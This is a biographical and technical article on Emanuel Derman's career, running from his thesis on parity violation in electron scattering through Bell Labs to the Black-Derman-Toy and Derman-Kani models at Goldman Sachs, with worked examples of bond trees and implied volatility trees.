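# Emanuel Derman: from particle physics to Goldman Sachs to Columbia University

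## Physics and Bell Labs, 1962–1985

Emanuel Derman, born in Cape Town in 1945, is a theoretical physicist who became one of Wall Street's best-known quants, the quantitative analysts who build mathematical models and software for trading and risk management. At Goldman Sachs he helped create two models that became industry standards, the Black-Derman-Toy model of interest rates and the Derman-Kani model of option prices. He later directed Columbia University's financial engineering program and wrote books and essays on the limits of such models.

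### From Cape Town to Columbia

Derman started at the University of Cape Town in 1962. He recalled in *Interviews with Researchers Who Started their Career in Physics but Moved to Finance* (2020) that South Africa followed the British system, in which students chose a field permanently at about 16. He chose science, though he would have liked more of the humanities. He took physics, chemistry, pure mathematics and applied mathematics, and gladly dropped chemistry after a year. He stayed for an honors year in applied mathematics because that department taught theoretical physics better than the physics department did. The year covered general relativity and attempts at a unified field theory.

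Anyone serious about theoretical physics had to go abroad, and in 1966 a fellowship took Derman to Columbia University in New York. He knew little modern physics when he arrived. Quantum mechanics that had seemed esoteric in Cape Town was routine at Columbia, and he spent several years catching up. His doctorate under the physicist Norman Christ took seven years, according to *The great escape to Wall Street*, Physics World's review of Derman's 2004 memoir *My Life as a Quant*. His field was phenomenology, the branch of theory that works out what experimenters ought to measure.

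### The thesis problem

The weak force causes some kinds of radioactive decay. In the weak processes that physicists knew well around 1970, electric charge moves from one particle to another. For example, a neutrino, which has no charge, strikes a nucleus and comes out as an electron. Physicists call this a charged current. In a neutral current, no charge moves, so a neutrino stays a neutrino and an electron stays an electron. Few physicists expected to find neutral currents. Galison (1983), in *First neutral-current experiments*, quotes a section heading from a widely used 1969 textbook, "Absence of Neutral Lepton Currents". Yet Steven Weinberg in 1967, and Abdus Salam soon after, had proposed a single theory of the weak and electromagnetic forces that required a neutral current. In 1971 Gerard 't Hooft showed that theories of this type give finite, usable answers, and theorists began to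 take the idea seriously.

The neutral current is hard to detect with electrons because electrons also scatter off protons electromagnetically, and this much larger effect hides the weak one. Derman's thesis dealt with a way around this problem that relies on parity, or mirror symmetry. A force respects parity if every process it causes is as likely as its mirror image. Electromagnetism respects parity, but the weak force does not, as physicists had discovered to their surprise in the 1950s.

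Physicists call an electron right-handed if its spin points along its direction of motion and left-handed if its spin points backward. A mirror turns one into the other. If an experimenter fires equal numbers of each at a target that has no handedness, and electromagnetism alone is at work, equal numbers scatter. If the numbers differ, some other force has contributed, and since the electron is still an electron afterward, that force acted without transferring charge. The test would miss a neutral current that conserved parity, because it would produce no difference, and some rival theories included such currents.

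The difference is small, but much larger than one might fear. In quantum mechanics each force contributes an amplitude, and the probability of scattering is the square of the sum:

(e + w)² = e² + 2ew + w²

Here e is the electromagnetic amplitude and w the weak one. If w is one ten-thousandth of e, the purely weak term w² is one part in 100 million, too small to measure, while the cross term 2ew is two parts in 10,000. The cross term is the one that changes with handedness. Its share of the total grows with Q², the square of the momentum that the electron transfers to the target, so experiments benefit from high energy.

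Derman's 80-page thesis was titled *Tests for a weak neutral current in l± + N → l± + anything at high energy* (1973). The l stands for an electron or its heavier relative the muon, N for a proton or neutron, and "anything" for whatever else the collision produces. Derman used the parton model, in which the electron strikes one of the quarks inside the proton. He published a paper on the problem in *Physical Review D* the same year.

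### The 1978 experiment

A team of twenty led by Charles Prescott and Richard Taylor made the measurement at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) in the spring of 1978. They were after the asymmetry

A = (σR − σL) / (σR + σL)

where σR and σL are the scattering rates for right- and left-handed electrons. Theory put it near 10⁻⁴ times Q², with Q² in units of (GeV/c)². To test that, they needed an accuracy of about 10⁻⁵, which by ordinary counting statistics takes some ten billion scattered electrons, as Prescott (1978), in *Parity Violation in Inelastic Scattering of Polarized Electrons*, explained. The accelerator delivered 120 pulses a second, or about ten million a day. Finishing in a day therefore meant catching a thousand electrons from each pulse, and a pulse lasted 1.5 millionths of a second. No electronics of the time could count them singly, so the team measured the total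 signal from each pulse instead.

In *Parity Non-Conservation in Inelastic Electron Scattering*, Prescott, Atwood and colleagues (1978) describe knocking electrons out of a gallium arsenide crystal with circularly polarized laser light, whose direction of rotation set the electrons' handedness. A voltage on an optical cell reversed this handedness at random from pulse to pulse, so slow drifts in the equipment affected both kinds of electrons alike. The electron beam's polarization averaged 37%. The electrons, at 16 to 22 GeV, hit a 30-centimeter cell of liquid deuterium (heavy hydrogen), and magnets steered those that scattered at 4 degrees into two separate detectors.

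Most of the effort went into ruling out a false signal. Turning a prism in the laser's path by 90 degrees reversed the electrons' handedness without touching the electronics, and the measured asymmetry changed sign as expected. At 45 degrees the beam had no net handedness and the asymmetry vanished. The team also changed the beam energy. Magnets bent the beam on its way to the target, and the electrons' spin turned faster than their path did, so each extra 3.2 GeV reversed their handedness. The asymmetry changed with energy in the same way. After hearing Prescott talk at Caltech, Richard Feynman asked how the team knew that the detectors responded equally to left- and right-handed electrons. They had theoretical reasons but no direct test. Feynman told Prescott that he believed the result but thought they should have checked.

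For deuterium the team found A/Q² = (−9.5 ± 1.6) × 10⁻⁵, nearly six times the error. At the average Q² of 1.6, about 10,003 left-handed electrons scattered for every 10,000 right-handed ones. The one adjustable number in the Weinberg-Salam prediction is sin²θW, which sets how the weak and electromagnetic forces mix. The SLAC result gave a value of 0.20 ± 0.03, in line with earlier neutrino experiments. It also ruled out theories in which the neutral current conserves parity.

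The result carried extra weight because in 1977 groups in Seattle and Oxford had looked for the same violation in bismuth atoms, seen nothing, and announced that the Weinberg-Salam prediction was wrong. A "hybrid" version of the theory could fit both the bismuth results and SLAC's first data, so the team ran the experiment again in the fall of 1978 over a wider range of energies and ruled out the hybrid version. The bismuth measurements later turned out to be mistaken.

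### What SLAC owed to Derman

The physics papers give Derman a smaller part in this experiment than some short biographies do, which present it as one that his thesis proposed and SLAC then carried out. Prescott (1992), in *Weak-Electromagnetic Interference in Polarized eD Scattering*, dates his own interest to 1970. By early 1971 he was planning a search with Vernon Hughes of Yale, who was building a polarized electron source, and SLAC approved a first attempt, called E95, in June 1972. All of this came before Derman's paper. Prescott found no ready-made theory of polarized scattering in the literature and adapted some from a paper by Stephen Adler. He credits the basic idea to the Soviet physicist Yakov Zel'dovich, who had written in the late 1950s about future experiments with polarized high-energy electrons.

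E95 could not have detected a weak neutral current, though, as stated in its proposal, because its beam was far too feeble. In 1974, Edward Garwin of SLAC and two colleagues in Zurich suggested gallium arsenide as a beam source. With this source, a better spectrometer and a longer target, the new experiment gathered data about 3,750 times faster than E95. The physics had also become more urgent, since experimenters at CERN had by then seen neutral currents with neutrinos. In *Richard E. Taylor*, an autobiographical note, Taylor recalls being "not very encouraging" to colleagues who wanted to continue after the first attempt, and says that interest rose sharply after the CERN discovery and the theoretical work of 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman.

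Derman contributed to the theory behind the experiment. The 1978 paper cites seven calculations of the expected effect, and his is second on the list, after one published in 1972 by Love and colleagues. Prescott's history mentions neither Derman nor the other six calculations. Derman was working on the right problem early, before experimenters could detect the effect, but nothing in the SLAC papers suggests that the experiment would have gone differently without him. In the 2020 interviews, he describes his role fairly modestly, saying he wrote a paper on a then-unseen effect that later helped to establish the Standard Model, today's accepted theory of particles.

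### Seven years of temporary posts

The thesis did not lead to a permanent job. Derman spent two years each at the University of Pennsylvania, Oxford and Rockefeller University in New York. He blames the hiring that followed the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957, which filled American physics departments with young tenured professors and left few places by the 1970s. The *Physics World* review puts more weight on the oil crisis and the cuts in government science funding that followed it. The two explanations are compatible. Physicists of his generation took a string of two-year posts without retirement benefits until they either got a tenure-track job or gave up.

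In 1979 Derman got a tenure-track job at the University of Colorado at Boulder. His wife, a molecular biologist at Rockefeller, could not find a position there, so she stayed in New York with their two-year-old son. After a year Derman resigned and returned to New York. The work had also worn on him. He told Caravanos (2005), in *Bringing a Scientific Perspective to Wall Street*, that research was "hard, lonely work" and that when it stalled there was nothing else to do. But he had stuck with it through six years of postdoctoral jobs, and he left physics because of the separation.

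### Equations at Bell Labs

From 1980 to 1985 Derman worked in the Business Analysis Systems Center at Bell Laboratories, the AT&T research arm where the C programming language and the UNIX operating system were developed. A chapter summary of his memoir on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's site describes this period as "working for money rather than love", but also includes the line "creating software is beautiful".

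Derman created languages for financial modeling. In most programming languages of the period, as he later put it, the user gave the computer a series of commands to carry out step by step. His language HEQS (Hierarchical Equation Solver) was non-procedural, according to Slashdot's 2005 review of his memoir, *My Life as a Quant*. In a non-procedural language, the user states what is true and the computer determines the order of the work. Van Wyk and Derman published the approach in *A simple equation solver and its application to financial modelling* (1984).

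A small invented business shows the benefit:

- revenue = price × units
- cost = 30 + 0.4 × revenue
- profit = revenue − cost

With a price of 2 and sales of 100 units, revenue is 200, cost is 110 and profit is 90. An ordinary program can calculate these by working down the list of equations. But it runs only from units to profit, so if a manager asks how many units the firm must sell to make a profit of 120, somebody has to rearrange the algebra and write a new program. With an equation solver, the user deletes the figure for units, types in profit = 120, and gets 125. Simple methods for linear equations cannot handle price × units when both are unknown, but once the user supplies the price, the equation becomes linear and the solver can find the remaining values.

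Derman liked the programming at Bell Labs but disliked the hierarchy. Meanwhile, Wall Street had begun to hire people like him. He told Caravanos that interest rates had climbed to around 15% in the years after the 1973 oil crisis, and that bond prices, which everyone had thought of as stable, began to swing. Banks needed mathematics and software that their own staff could not supply, so they recruited from physics departments and Bell Labs. Derman left for Goldman Sachs in 1985.

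### Options and replication

The theory he had to learn there starts with the option, which gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something at a fixed price, called the strike. An option to buy is a call, and an option to sell is a put. The owner of a call struck at 100 makes 10 if the stock ends at 110 and lets the option expire if the stock ends at 90.

What is such a call worth today? The obvious approach is to estimate the odds of a rise, but people disagree about the odds. Replication gets around the disagreement by pricing the option at the cost of a mix of simpler securities that pays the same in every outcome the model allows. Take a stock that stands at 100 and will go to either 110 or 90, and let the interest rate be zero. Buy h shares and borrow an amount b. To match the call, the mix has to satisfy two equations:

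- 110h − b = 10
- 90h − b = 0

The solution is to buy half a share and borrow 45. If the stock rises, the half share is worth 55, and 10 remains after repaying the loan. If it falls, the half share is worth 45 and nothing remains. The half share costs 50 and the loan covers 45 of that, so the call is worth 5. If someone offers 6 for the call, a trader can sell it, spend 5 on the half share and loan, and keep 1 whatever happens.

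The call's value depends on how far the stock can move, not on the odds of a rise. An optimist and a pessimist who both see the stock trading at 100 should therefore agree that the call is worth 5. If the stock could move to 120 or 80 instead, the matching mix would be half a share and a loan of 40, and the call would be worth 10. Volatility measures this spread as the typical size of an asset's price changes, stated as an annual percentage. A stock at 100 with a volatility of 20% will finish the year between 80 and 120 roughly two times in three.

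Real stocks have more than two possible future prices, but one can divide a year into many short steps, allow one move up or down in each, and recalculate the mix every time the price changes. As the steps shrink toward zero, the result becomes the Black-Scholes model, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, the year of Derman's thesis. The model assumes that traders can adjust the mix continuously and at no cost, and that the stock's volatility stays constant over the life of the option. The formula's inputs are the stock price, the strike, the time left, the interest rate and the volatility, and a trader can look up all of them except the volatility.

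## Goldman Sachs and the Black-Derman-Toy interest-rate model, 1985–1990

Derman joined Goldman Sachs at the end of 1985. He started in the Financial Strategies Group, which built models and software for the firm's bond traders. Ravi Dattatreya, a colleague there, assigned him to the growing business in options on US Treasury bonds.

Interest rates were falling from their peak, and bond funds that wanted more income were selling call options on bonds they owned. Goldman bought these calls and offset the risk with listed contracts in Chicago. Derman recalled in TradingMarkets' *The King of Quants* that the calls and the contracts did not match perfectly, so the desk needed a model to hedge the difference.

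### Why a bond is not a stock

The simplest way to value a bond option was to put the bond's price where Black-Scholes has a stock price. But as Derman explains in *Reflections on Fischer*, an essay on Fischer Black, uncertainty about a stock price keeps growing with time, while a bond's price has to converge on the face value it repays on a fixed date. Suppose a one-year bond with a face value of 100 sells for 91. Treated as a stock with a volatility of 10%, it would finish the year between about 90 and 110 two times in three, but it actually finishes at 100. The method would therefore put a price on the right to buy the bond at 105 on that day, which is worth nothing. The error matters little for a short-dated option on a 30-year bond, but it grows as the option's expiry gets closer to the bond's maturity.

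Dattatreya had already improved on this by letting the bond's yield vary instead of its price. The yield is the annual return to someone who buys the bond and holds it to maturity. However much the yield varies, the bond's price at maturity is still its face value. Derman rewrote this model in the language C and gave it an interface that was easier to use.

At longer maturities, the model violated put-call parity. Someone who buys a call and sells a put with the same strike and expiry has in effect agreed to buy the bond at the strike, so the difference between the two option prices must equal the value of that agreement. Part of the problem was a mistake in handling accrued interest, the part of the next coupon that a bond's seller has already earned. Derman corrected it, but the model had a more basic flaw. It used one rate for the bond's yield and another to discount the option's payoff,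 and moved them up and down together. As a result, the average discount rate across all outcomes no longer matched the market rate the trader had entered. Derman could adjust the starting rate to make them match, but he had to do it again for each bond, and it hardly worked for options that could be exercised early.

Pedersen, Shiu and Thorlacius (1989), in *Arbitrage-Free Pricing of Interest-Rate Contingent Claims*, found that some adaptations of stock-option models to bonds besides Goldman's also broke put-call parity or produced negative interest rates. A ten-year bond becomes a nine-year bond after a year, so nobody can model one bond in isolation. According to Derman (2024), in *About Fischer Black*, modelers and traders realized that they had to model the whole yield curve, meaning the yields of bonds of every maturity at once.

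### Joining Black and Toy

Black ran the Quantitative Strategies group in Goldman's equities division and was the firm's authority on options. He and a colleague, Bill Toy, had already begun a new bond-option model when Derman went to show him the existing one in 1986. The computer crashed almost as soon as the demonstration started, before Black had seen the model produce a number. He spent the next hour criticizing the frozen screen, including Derman's abbreviation of "duration" to "durn". A few days later he let Derman join the project.

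In its corporate history, Goldman Sachs traces the model to Stephen Friedman and Robert Rubin, co-heads of fixed income, who wanted to understand losses on bond trades in 1986. Derman, in his accounts, says the demand came from the options traders. Both could be true, since falling rates were exposing bad hedges across the division.

### From Vasicek to Ho and Lee

Oldrich Vasicek published the classic early model of interest rates in 1977. It describes random movements in the short rate, the interest rate for the shortest period, and derives the price of every bond from them. Vasicek's short rate is mean-reverting, which means it tends to drift back toward a long-run level when it is unusually high or low. But the model has only four adjustable numbers. Backus, Foresi and Zin (1996), in *Arbitrage Opportunities in Arbitrage-Free Models of Bond Pricing*, note that these and the current short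 rate can match only five points on the yield curve. The model can therefore misprice the bond underlying an option, which makes it of little use to an options trader.

In 1986 Thomas Ho and Sang Bin Lee reversed the procedure. They took current bond prices as given and let the drift in rates differ from period to period, so that the model reproduced every price. Choosing inputs to match market prices is called calibration. However, their model used a single volatility for all dates, and its rates could fall below zero.

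Black, Derman and Toy kept the calibration and added a second set of inputs, the volatility of the yield at each maturity. They also made rates move by percentages instead of fixed amounts, which keeps rates positive. In *My Life as a Quant*, Derman says the three wanted a model that was simple (one random factor), consistent (it priced every bond correctly) and reasonably realistic (its future yield curves moved through ranges similar to those of real curves).

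### Building the tree

Black, Derman and Toy (1990), in *A One-Factor Model of Interest Rates and Its Application to Treasury Bond Options*, derive all bond prices from a branching tree of short rates. The tree starts at today's one-year rate. A year later the rate takes one of two values, with equal odds. A year after that it takes one of three, because a rise followed by a fall leads to the same place as a fall followed by a rise. At any one date, each rate equals the next one down multiplied by

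exp(2σ√Δt)

where σ is the short rate's volatility at that date and Δt is the length of a step in years. The 2 follows from the equal odds. Two equally likely values each lie one standard deviation from their midpoint, so they are two standard deviations apart. The standard deviation here is σ√Δt, measured on the logarithm of the rate.

The modeler fixes the odds at one half and then adjusts the rates until the tree gives the right bond prices, so the odds are not a forecast.

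Pricing runs backward from the end of the tree, where the payments are known. With one-year steps, the value at each earlier point is

½ × (value if the rate rises + value if it falls) / (1 + short rate)

Calibration runs forward, one date at a time. Each date has two unknowns, the lowest rate and the spacing between rates, which together determine the other rates at that date. The yield on the bond that matures one step later and the volatility of that yield give the two equations needed to solve for them. Boyle, Tan and Tian (2001), in *Calibrating the Black–Derman–Toy model*, give exact solutions for the first step. For later steps, a computer usually finds the rates by repeated approximation.

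### An example

Take a one-year yield of 10%, a two-year yield of 11%, and a volatility of 19% for the two-year yield. A two-year zero-coupon bond, which pays 100 at maturity and nothing before, costs 100/1.11², or 81.16. In a year's time it will have one year left, so its yield will then be the short rate. The two possible short rates must therefore satisfy

- r_up = r_down × exp(2 × 0.19) = 1.462 × r_down
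- ½ × [100/(1 + r_up) + 100/(1 + r_down)] / 1.10 = 81.16

The solution is 14.32% and 9.79%. After a year the bond is worth about 87.47 at the higher rate or 91.08 at the lower one.

A one-year call on this bond struck at 89 pays nothing in the first case and 2.08 in the second. The average is 1.04, and discounting at 10% gives 0.95.

Replication gives the same answer. A trader buys 0.577 of the two-year bond for 46.85 and borrows 45.90 of that, for a net cost of 0.95. The loan repayment in a year is 50.49. If rates rise, the bond holding is worth 50.49, just enough to repay the loan. If rates fall, it is worth 52.57, leaving 2.08 after repayment. The figure 0.577 is as useful to the desk as the price because it is the amount of the bond needed to hedge the option.

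If the three-year yield is 12% and its volatility is 18%, the tree's next short rates, two years from now, are 19.42%, 13.77% and 9.76%. Each is about 1.41 times the one below, which means a short-rate volatility of 17.2%. The example uses one-year steps to keep the arithmetic short. In practice Derman and Toy used monthly, weekly or sometimes daily steps, in trees with hundreds or thousands of periods.

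The finished tree prices any security whose payments depend on interest rates, and it discounts all such securities in the same way. Two securities with the same payments always get the same price, so put-call parity holds without adjustment.

### The continuous-time equation

As the steps shrink toward zero, the tree becomes

d ln r = [θ(t) + (σ′(t)/σ(t)) ln r] dt + σ(t) dW

The left side is the change in the logarithm of the short rate r, which is roughly its percentage change. On the right:

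- θ(t) is a drift that varies with the date t. Calibration sets it so that the model matches today's yield curve.
- σ(t) is the short rate's volatility at date t, and dW is a random shock, so σ(t) dW is the unpredictable part of the move.
- σ′(t) is the speed at which the volatility changes over time. When volatility is falling, σ′(t)/σ(t) is negative and the term pulls high and low rates back toward each other. When volatility is constant, the term disappears.

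Black wanted no equations in the paper, so the first draft had none. Derman, who was used to writing for physicists, first put the formulas into words, but he called the result "often impenetrable" and had to redraft it repeatedly. He came to think that the model spread because of the plain explanation, since many people who priced options at the time did not know the calculus of random processes.

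According to the trade magazine *Risk*, Goldman's traders were using the model by 1987, three years before the *Financial Analysts Journal* published it. Black saw no harm in releasing ideas. He thought much of a model's value lay in the trading software around it, which the firm kept. In 1996, Backus and colleagues described the model as "close to an industry standard".

### Objections and later models

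In the tree, a single random move drives every interest rate, so all bond prices rise or fall together. Lyuu (2011) points out that in practice short-term and long-term rates are partly independent. The model will therefore misprice a contract that depends on how closely they move together, such as an option on the gap between ten-year and two-year yields.

Black knew this. In 1986 and 1987, while the three were still learning how to implement the tree, he wanted to drop it for a two-factor version. Derman was more attached to it and half-thought of it as a grand unified theory of interest rates. Black called it an "as-if" model because it treats bond investors as if they cared only about short rates, an assumption that might work for simple Treasury options but fail for other securities. Derman later came to agree. In the early 1990s, David Heath, Robert Jarrow and Andrew Morton provided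 the general solution, a framework in which several random factors can move the whole curve. The LIBOR market model later applied the same approach to the rates behind commonly traded contracts.

The treatment of mean reversion is harder to defend. The strength of mean reversion is σ′(t)/σ(t), so a trader who enters the volatilities also fixes the mean reversion, plausible or not. In the example, the short-rate volatility falls from 19% to 17.2%. The average rate a year later is 16% higher than a starting rate of 14.32% but 20% higher than a starting rate of 9.79%, so the gap narrows in percentage terms. With equal volatilities, the two percentage increases would have been the same.

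Backus and colleagues tested how much this matters in a hypothetical market where rates follow a version of Vasicek's model, with mean reversion estimated from US government yields of 1982–91. A simplified Black-Derman-Toy model, fitted to options on the shortest bonds, overpriced options on long bonds. Bond options differ both in when they expire and in how long the bond lasts, so their prices form a table, which a single row of volatilities generally cannot fit. The full model shares this limitation, but the size of the error may not carry over, because the simplified version left out the mean reversion that falling volatilities produce in the full model.

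However, the link has the advantage of making the spread of rates at any date depend only on that date's volatility. This helps in matching the prices of interest-rate caps, contracts that pay when a floating rate rises above a set level. Kazziha and Rebonato, in *Unconditional Variance, Mean Reversion and Short Rate Volatility*, call that calibration "notoriously simple".

Derman accidentally found a way to break the link between mean reversion and volatility while trying to speed up the tree. He let the time steps grow longer along the tree and found that he could no longer calibrate it to some yield curves. Black saw, without writing any equations, that the uneven steps had introduced mean reversion. Black and Piotr Karasinski developed the idea into their 1991 model, which sets mean reversion separately from volatility. John Hull and Alan White added a flexible drift to Vasicek's model,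 which already had mean reversion.

Calibration can also fail outright. Boyle and colleagues showed that it has no solution for some plausible-looking inputs, particularly when yields rise steeply with maturity while their volatilities fall steeply. The computed rates then turn negative or explode. A user can avoid this by entering short-rate volatilities directly. Calibration then works whenever all forward rates (the rates for future periods implied by today's bond prices) are positive.

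The Black-Derman-Toy model keeps rates positive because it multiplies positive rates by positive factors. In 1990 this was an advantage over Ho and Lee's model, because few people expected investors to accept a negative rate when they could hold cash. It became a problem in the 2010s, when central banks in the euro area, Switzerland and Japan pushed rates below zero. The standard model cannot match negative rates. One remedy is to use the Hull-White model, which allows them. Another is to add a fixed amount to all rates before building the tree and subtract it afterward.

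A more basic complaint about every model in this family is that traders recalibrate it constantly, although it treats its volatilities as fixed in advance. Black and Karasinski acknowledged this about option pricing: "But a minute later, we start using a new volatility." Traders recalibrate because a model with yesterday's inputs misprices today's bonds, and they cannot quote options from it.

After leaving Goldman, Derman told *Risk* that the model looked "simplistic" beside its successors, but that its simplicity had been a virtue when practitioners knew less mathematics. Practitioners still use it to price bond options, swaptions (options to enter an interest-rate swap) and other contracts that depend mainly on the general level of rates. It is now also taught, for example in the University of Texas at Austin's *Black-Derman-Toy* lecture, which introduces the tree to actuarial mathematics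 students.

### A year at Salomon Brothers

Before leaving Goldman at the end of 1988, Derman built a software library to run the firm's fixed-income calculations. He then went to Salomon Brothers, a rival known for bond trading, to lead a group working on adjustable-rate mortgages, home loans whose interest rate resets at intervals. He had few opportunities to build models there.

Derman also disliked Salomon. *My Life as a Quant* describes research reports that the firm reprinted after removing the names of departed authors, until some listed no author. A friend told him that members of the quant group had to write their own code for even the simplest calculations because colleagues would not share theirs. John Meriwether's arbitrage traders sat apart and kept their models and data secret, but had access to everyone else's. Derman attributed much of the difference between Salomon and Goldman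 to ownership. Goldman was still a partnership, and its partners could not easily sell their stakes, so they had reason to stop colleagues from damaging the firm. The twelve more years he spent at Goldman before publishing this comparison may have influenced it. He stayed at Salomon for about a year.

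## Local volatility and the return to Goldman Sachs, 1990–2002

Fischer Black hired Derman back from Salomon into his Quantitative Strategies group in Goldman's equities division, then moved to the firm's asset management arm a week before Derman arrived, according to *Risk*. Derman took over the group in 1990 and ran it for ten years.

### The Quantitative Strategies group

The equities division had weaker models and software than fixed income. Derman once told Mike Mendelson, a friend in equity derivatives, that fixed-income people seemed smarter. Mendelson replied that being smart gave nobody a competitive advantage in equities.

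Derman's group wrote the software that traders used to manage their options around the world, including exotic options, which have nonstandard payoffs. The group also researched hedging, explained options to clients and published papers. The online archive *gs-quantitative-strategies-research-notes*, kept by a user called s0ap, holds 24 files of these papers, on subjects from convertible bonds to options on foreign indexes.

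One project tested how far trading costs and infrequent hedging pushed the cost of an option away from its Black-Scholes value. As Derman tells it, a colleague first ran the simulation with no trading costs, to check that it gave the Black-Scholes value. The result was slightly off, even when the hedge was adjusted 10,000 times in a year. Derman wrote his own version, and its result was off too. He took the puzzle to Black, who was briefly excited and said he had always thought there was something wrong with the replication method. Both programs turned out to have small, unrelated bugs.

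In *Interviews with Researchers Who Started their Career in Physics but Moved to Finance*, Derman named running this group, rather than either of his models, as his proudest achievement in finance. He said that trading firms prefer to disclose nothing, and that he had to push "slowly but firmly" before Goldman recognized the value of research to traders and clients. He also shielded his staff from people who thought only about the short term. He believes that groups like his no longer exist.

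### The volatility smile

Traders usually run the Black-Scholes formula backward, solving for the volatility that makes the formula match an option's market price. They call this the implied volatility. If the model were right, all options on an index would have the same implied volatility, because the model assumes the index has a single volatility.

US index options had roughly the same implied volatility at every strike until October 19, 1987, when the S&P 500 fell about 20% in a day. At a volatility of 20% a year, a typical daily move is about 1.3%, so a fall of that size is practically impossible under Black-Scholes. After the crash, investors paid more for puts with strikes well below the current index level, which would protect them against another crash, and the higher prices raised these options' implied volatility. *The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree* (1994), by Derman and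 his colleague Iraj Kani, shows that 47-day S&P 500 options on January 31, 1994 had higher implied volatilities at lower strikes. Traders call any such pattern a volatility smile, though for stock indexes it is mostly a one-sided slope. Derman became acutely aware of it in 1990, when he saw it on an option trader's screen in Tokyo.

Differences in implied volatility between expiry dates are easy to reconcile with Black-Scholes. Dupire (1993), in *Pricing and Hedging with Smiles*, gives the example of Japan's Nikkei index with implied volatility of 20% for six months and 18% for a year. Variance, the square of volatility, adds up over time, so the index could have a volatility of 20% in the first half of the year and about 15.7% in the second. This does not work for two options that differ only in strike, because Black-Scholes needs a different volatility for each, even though they cover the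 same index over the same period.

A trader can still quote a standard option by looking up its implied volatility, but exotic options are harder to price. For a call struck at 100 that becomes worthless if the index ever touches 120, Black-Scholes does not determine whether to use the volatility for a strike of 100, the one for 120, or something in between. The right hedge is uncertain even for a standard option, because the trader does not know what will happen to the implied volatility when the index moves.

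### Building the implied tree

Derman's team built a simple smile model soon after the Tokyo trip but put the research aside for more urgent work on exotics. He and Kani returned to it in 1993. They kept the branching tree of prices but let volatility vary from one point, or node, to the next, so that it depended on the index level and the date. They deduced this local volatility from option prices, much as one deduces short rates from bond yields in the Black-Derman-Toy tree.

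The tree grows one date at a time. Suppose the current date has n nodes, with known index levels s₁ to sₙ. The next date has n + 1 nodes, whose levels S₁ to Sₙ₊₁ are unknown. Each current node also has an unknown probability pᵢ of an up move, which makes 2n + 1 unknowns in total.

Market prices supply 2n equations. Half of them come from forward prices. From each node, the average of the two possible next levels must equal the forward price Fᵢ, the price agreed at that node for delivery one step later:

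pᵢSᵢ₊₁ + (1 − pᵢ)Sᵢ = Fᵢ

The other half come from options that expire at the next date, one struck at each current level sᵢ. With a zero interest rate, the price of such a call is

C(sᵢ) = λᵢpᵢ(Sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ) + Σ λⱼ(Fⱼ − sᵢ), summed over the nodes j above i

where λᵢ is today's price of a claim that pays 1 if the index reaches node i and nothing otherwise. The strike is chosen so that an up move from node i ends above it and a down move ends below it. Every node higher up contributes an amount that the forward prices already fix, so the equation involves only one new level and one new probability.

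Derman and Kani settled the one remaining unknown by centering the tree on today's index level. If the new date has an odd number of nodes, the middle one equals today's level. If it has an even number, the two middle levels multiply to the square of today's level. They then solved for the other levels one by one, using calls to work upward from the center and puts to work downward.

In this example, an index starts at 100, the interest rate is zero and each step lasts one year. Implied volatility is 20% at a strike of 100 and rises by one percentage point for every 10-point drop in the strike. Derman and Kani used an ordinary constant-volatility tree to convert implied volatilities into option prices, which gives 9.97 for the one-year call with a strike of 100. Combined with the centering rule and the forward price, this option price gives index levels of 122.14 and 81.87 after a year, with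 a 0.450 probability of the higher level.

After two years the middle level is 100. For the highest level S, the modeler uses a two-year call struck at 122.14. Its implied volatility is 17.8% and its price is 4.27. It pays only if the index rises twice, so

- 0.450 × p × (S − 122.14) = 4.27
- pS + (1 − p) × 100 = 122.14

The solution is p = 0.571 and S = 138.76. A put struck at 81.87 gives the lowest level in the same way, 61.34. With a constant volatility of 20%, the highest and lowest levels would have been 149.18 and 67.03, so the smile has pulled in the top of the tree and stretched the bottom. The local volatility at a node is

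ln(S_up / S_down) × √(p(1 − p) / Δt)

where Δt is the length of a step in years. It comes to 16.2% at 122.14 and 24.4% at 81.87.

The finished tree reproduces the option prices that went into it, and a trader can use it to price exotic options consistently with them.

The method can break down when a computed level falls outside the forward prices on either side of it, because the tree then allows a riskless profit and some probabilities turn negative. Härdle and Zheng point out in *How Precise Are Price Distributions Predicted by Implied Binomial Trees?* that the modeler then has to overwrite the level, which loses part of the smile. They compared the Derman-Kani tree with a later version by Stanko Barle and Nusret Cakici, which centers on the forward price instead of today's level. The two were about equally precise in most of their simulations, but the later version ran faster and did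 better at an interest rate of 20%.

Derman, Kani and Neil Chriss proposed another remedy in *Implied Trinomial Trees of the Volatility Smile*. A tree with three branches from each node has more unknowns than market prices can determine, so the modeler can choose all the index levels in advance and solve only for the probabilities.

### Dupire, Rubinstein and the continuous formula

Bruno Dupire independently had the same idea at the bank Paribas in London. His paper is dated April 1993, and *Risk* published a version, *Pricing with a smile*, in January 1994, a month before Derman and Kani's article. Mark Rubinstein of the University of California, Berkeley, published a third approach the same year. His tree starts from the range of final index levels implied by options with a single expiry and works backward, while the other two methods use options of every expiry.

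Dupire worked in continuous time. Option prices reveal how likely the index is to be at each level on each date, but many different random processes could produce those same likelihoods. Dupire showed that only one of them, under some technical conditions, also has the drift that replication requires. With a zero interest rate, its local volatility σ satisfies

σ²(K,T) = 2 (∂C/∂T) / (K² ∂²C/∂K²)

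- C is today's price of a call with strike K and expiry T.
- ∂C/∂T is the rate at which the call's price rises as its expiry moves later.
- ∂²C/∂K² measures how sharply call prices curve as the strike changes. It equals the probability density of the index at K on date T, in other words how likely the index is to be near K on that date.
- σ(K,T) is the local volatility when the index is at K on date T.

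A little extra time adds value to a call only if the index is near the strike, where a further move can determine whether the call pays off. The formula therefore divides the value of the extra time by the likelihood that the index is near the strike, which gives the variance at that point. If the interest rate r is positive, the numerator becomes 2(∂C/∂T + rK ∂C/∂K).

If an index is at 100 and all its options have an implied volatility of 20%, the formula should also give a local volatility of 20%. A one-year call struck at 100 gains value at a rate of 3.97 per year of added time to expiry, and the density at 100 is 0.01985. The formula gives 2 × 3.97 / (10,000 × 0.01985) = 0.04, whose square root is 20%.

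An exchange lists only some strikes and expiries, so a modeler has to fill the gaps with a smooth curve before taking these derivatives. Small errors in the curve can cause large errors in the local volatility.

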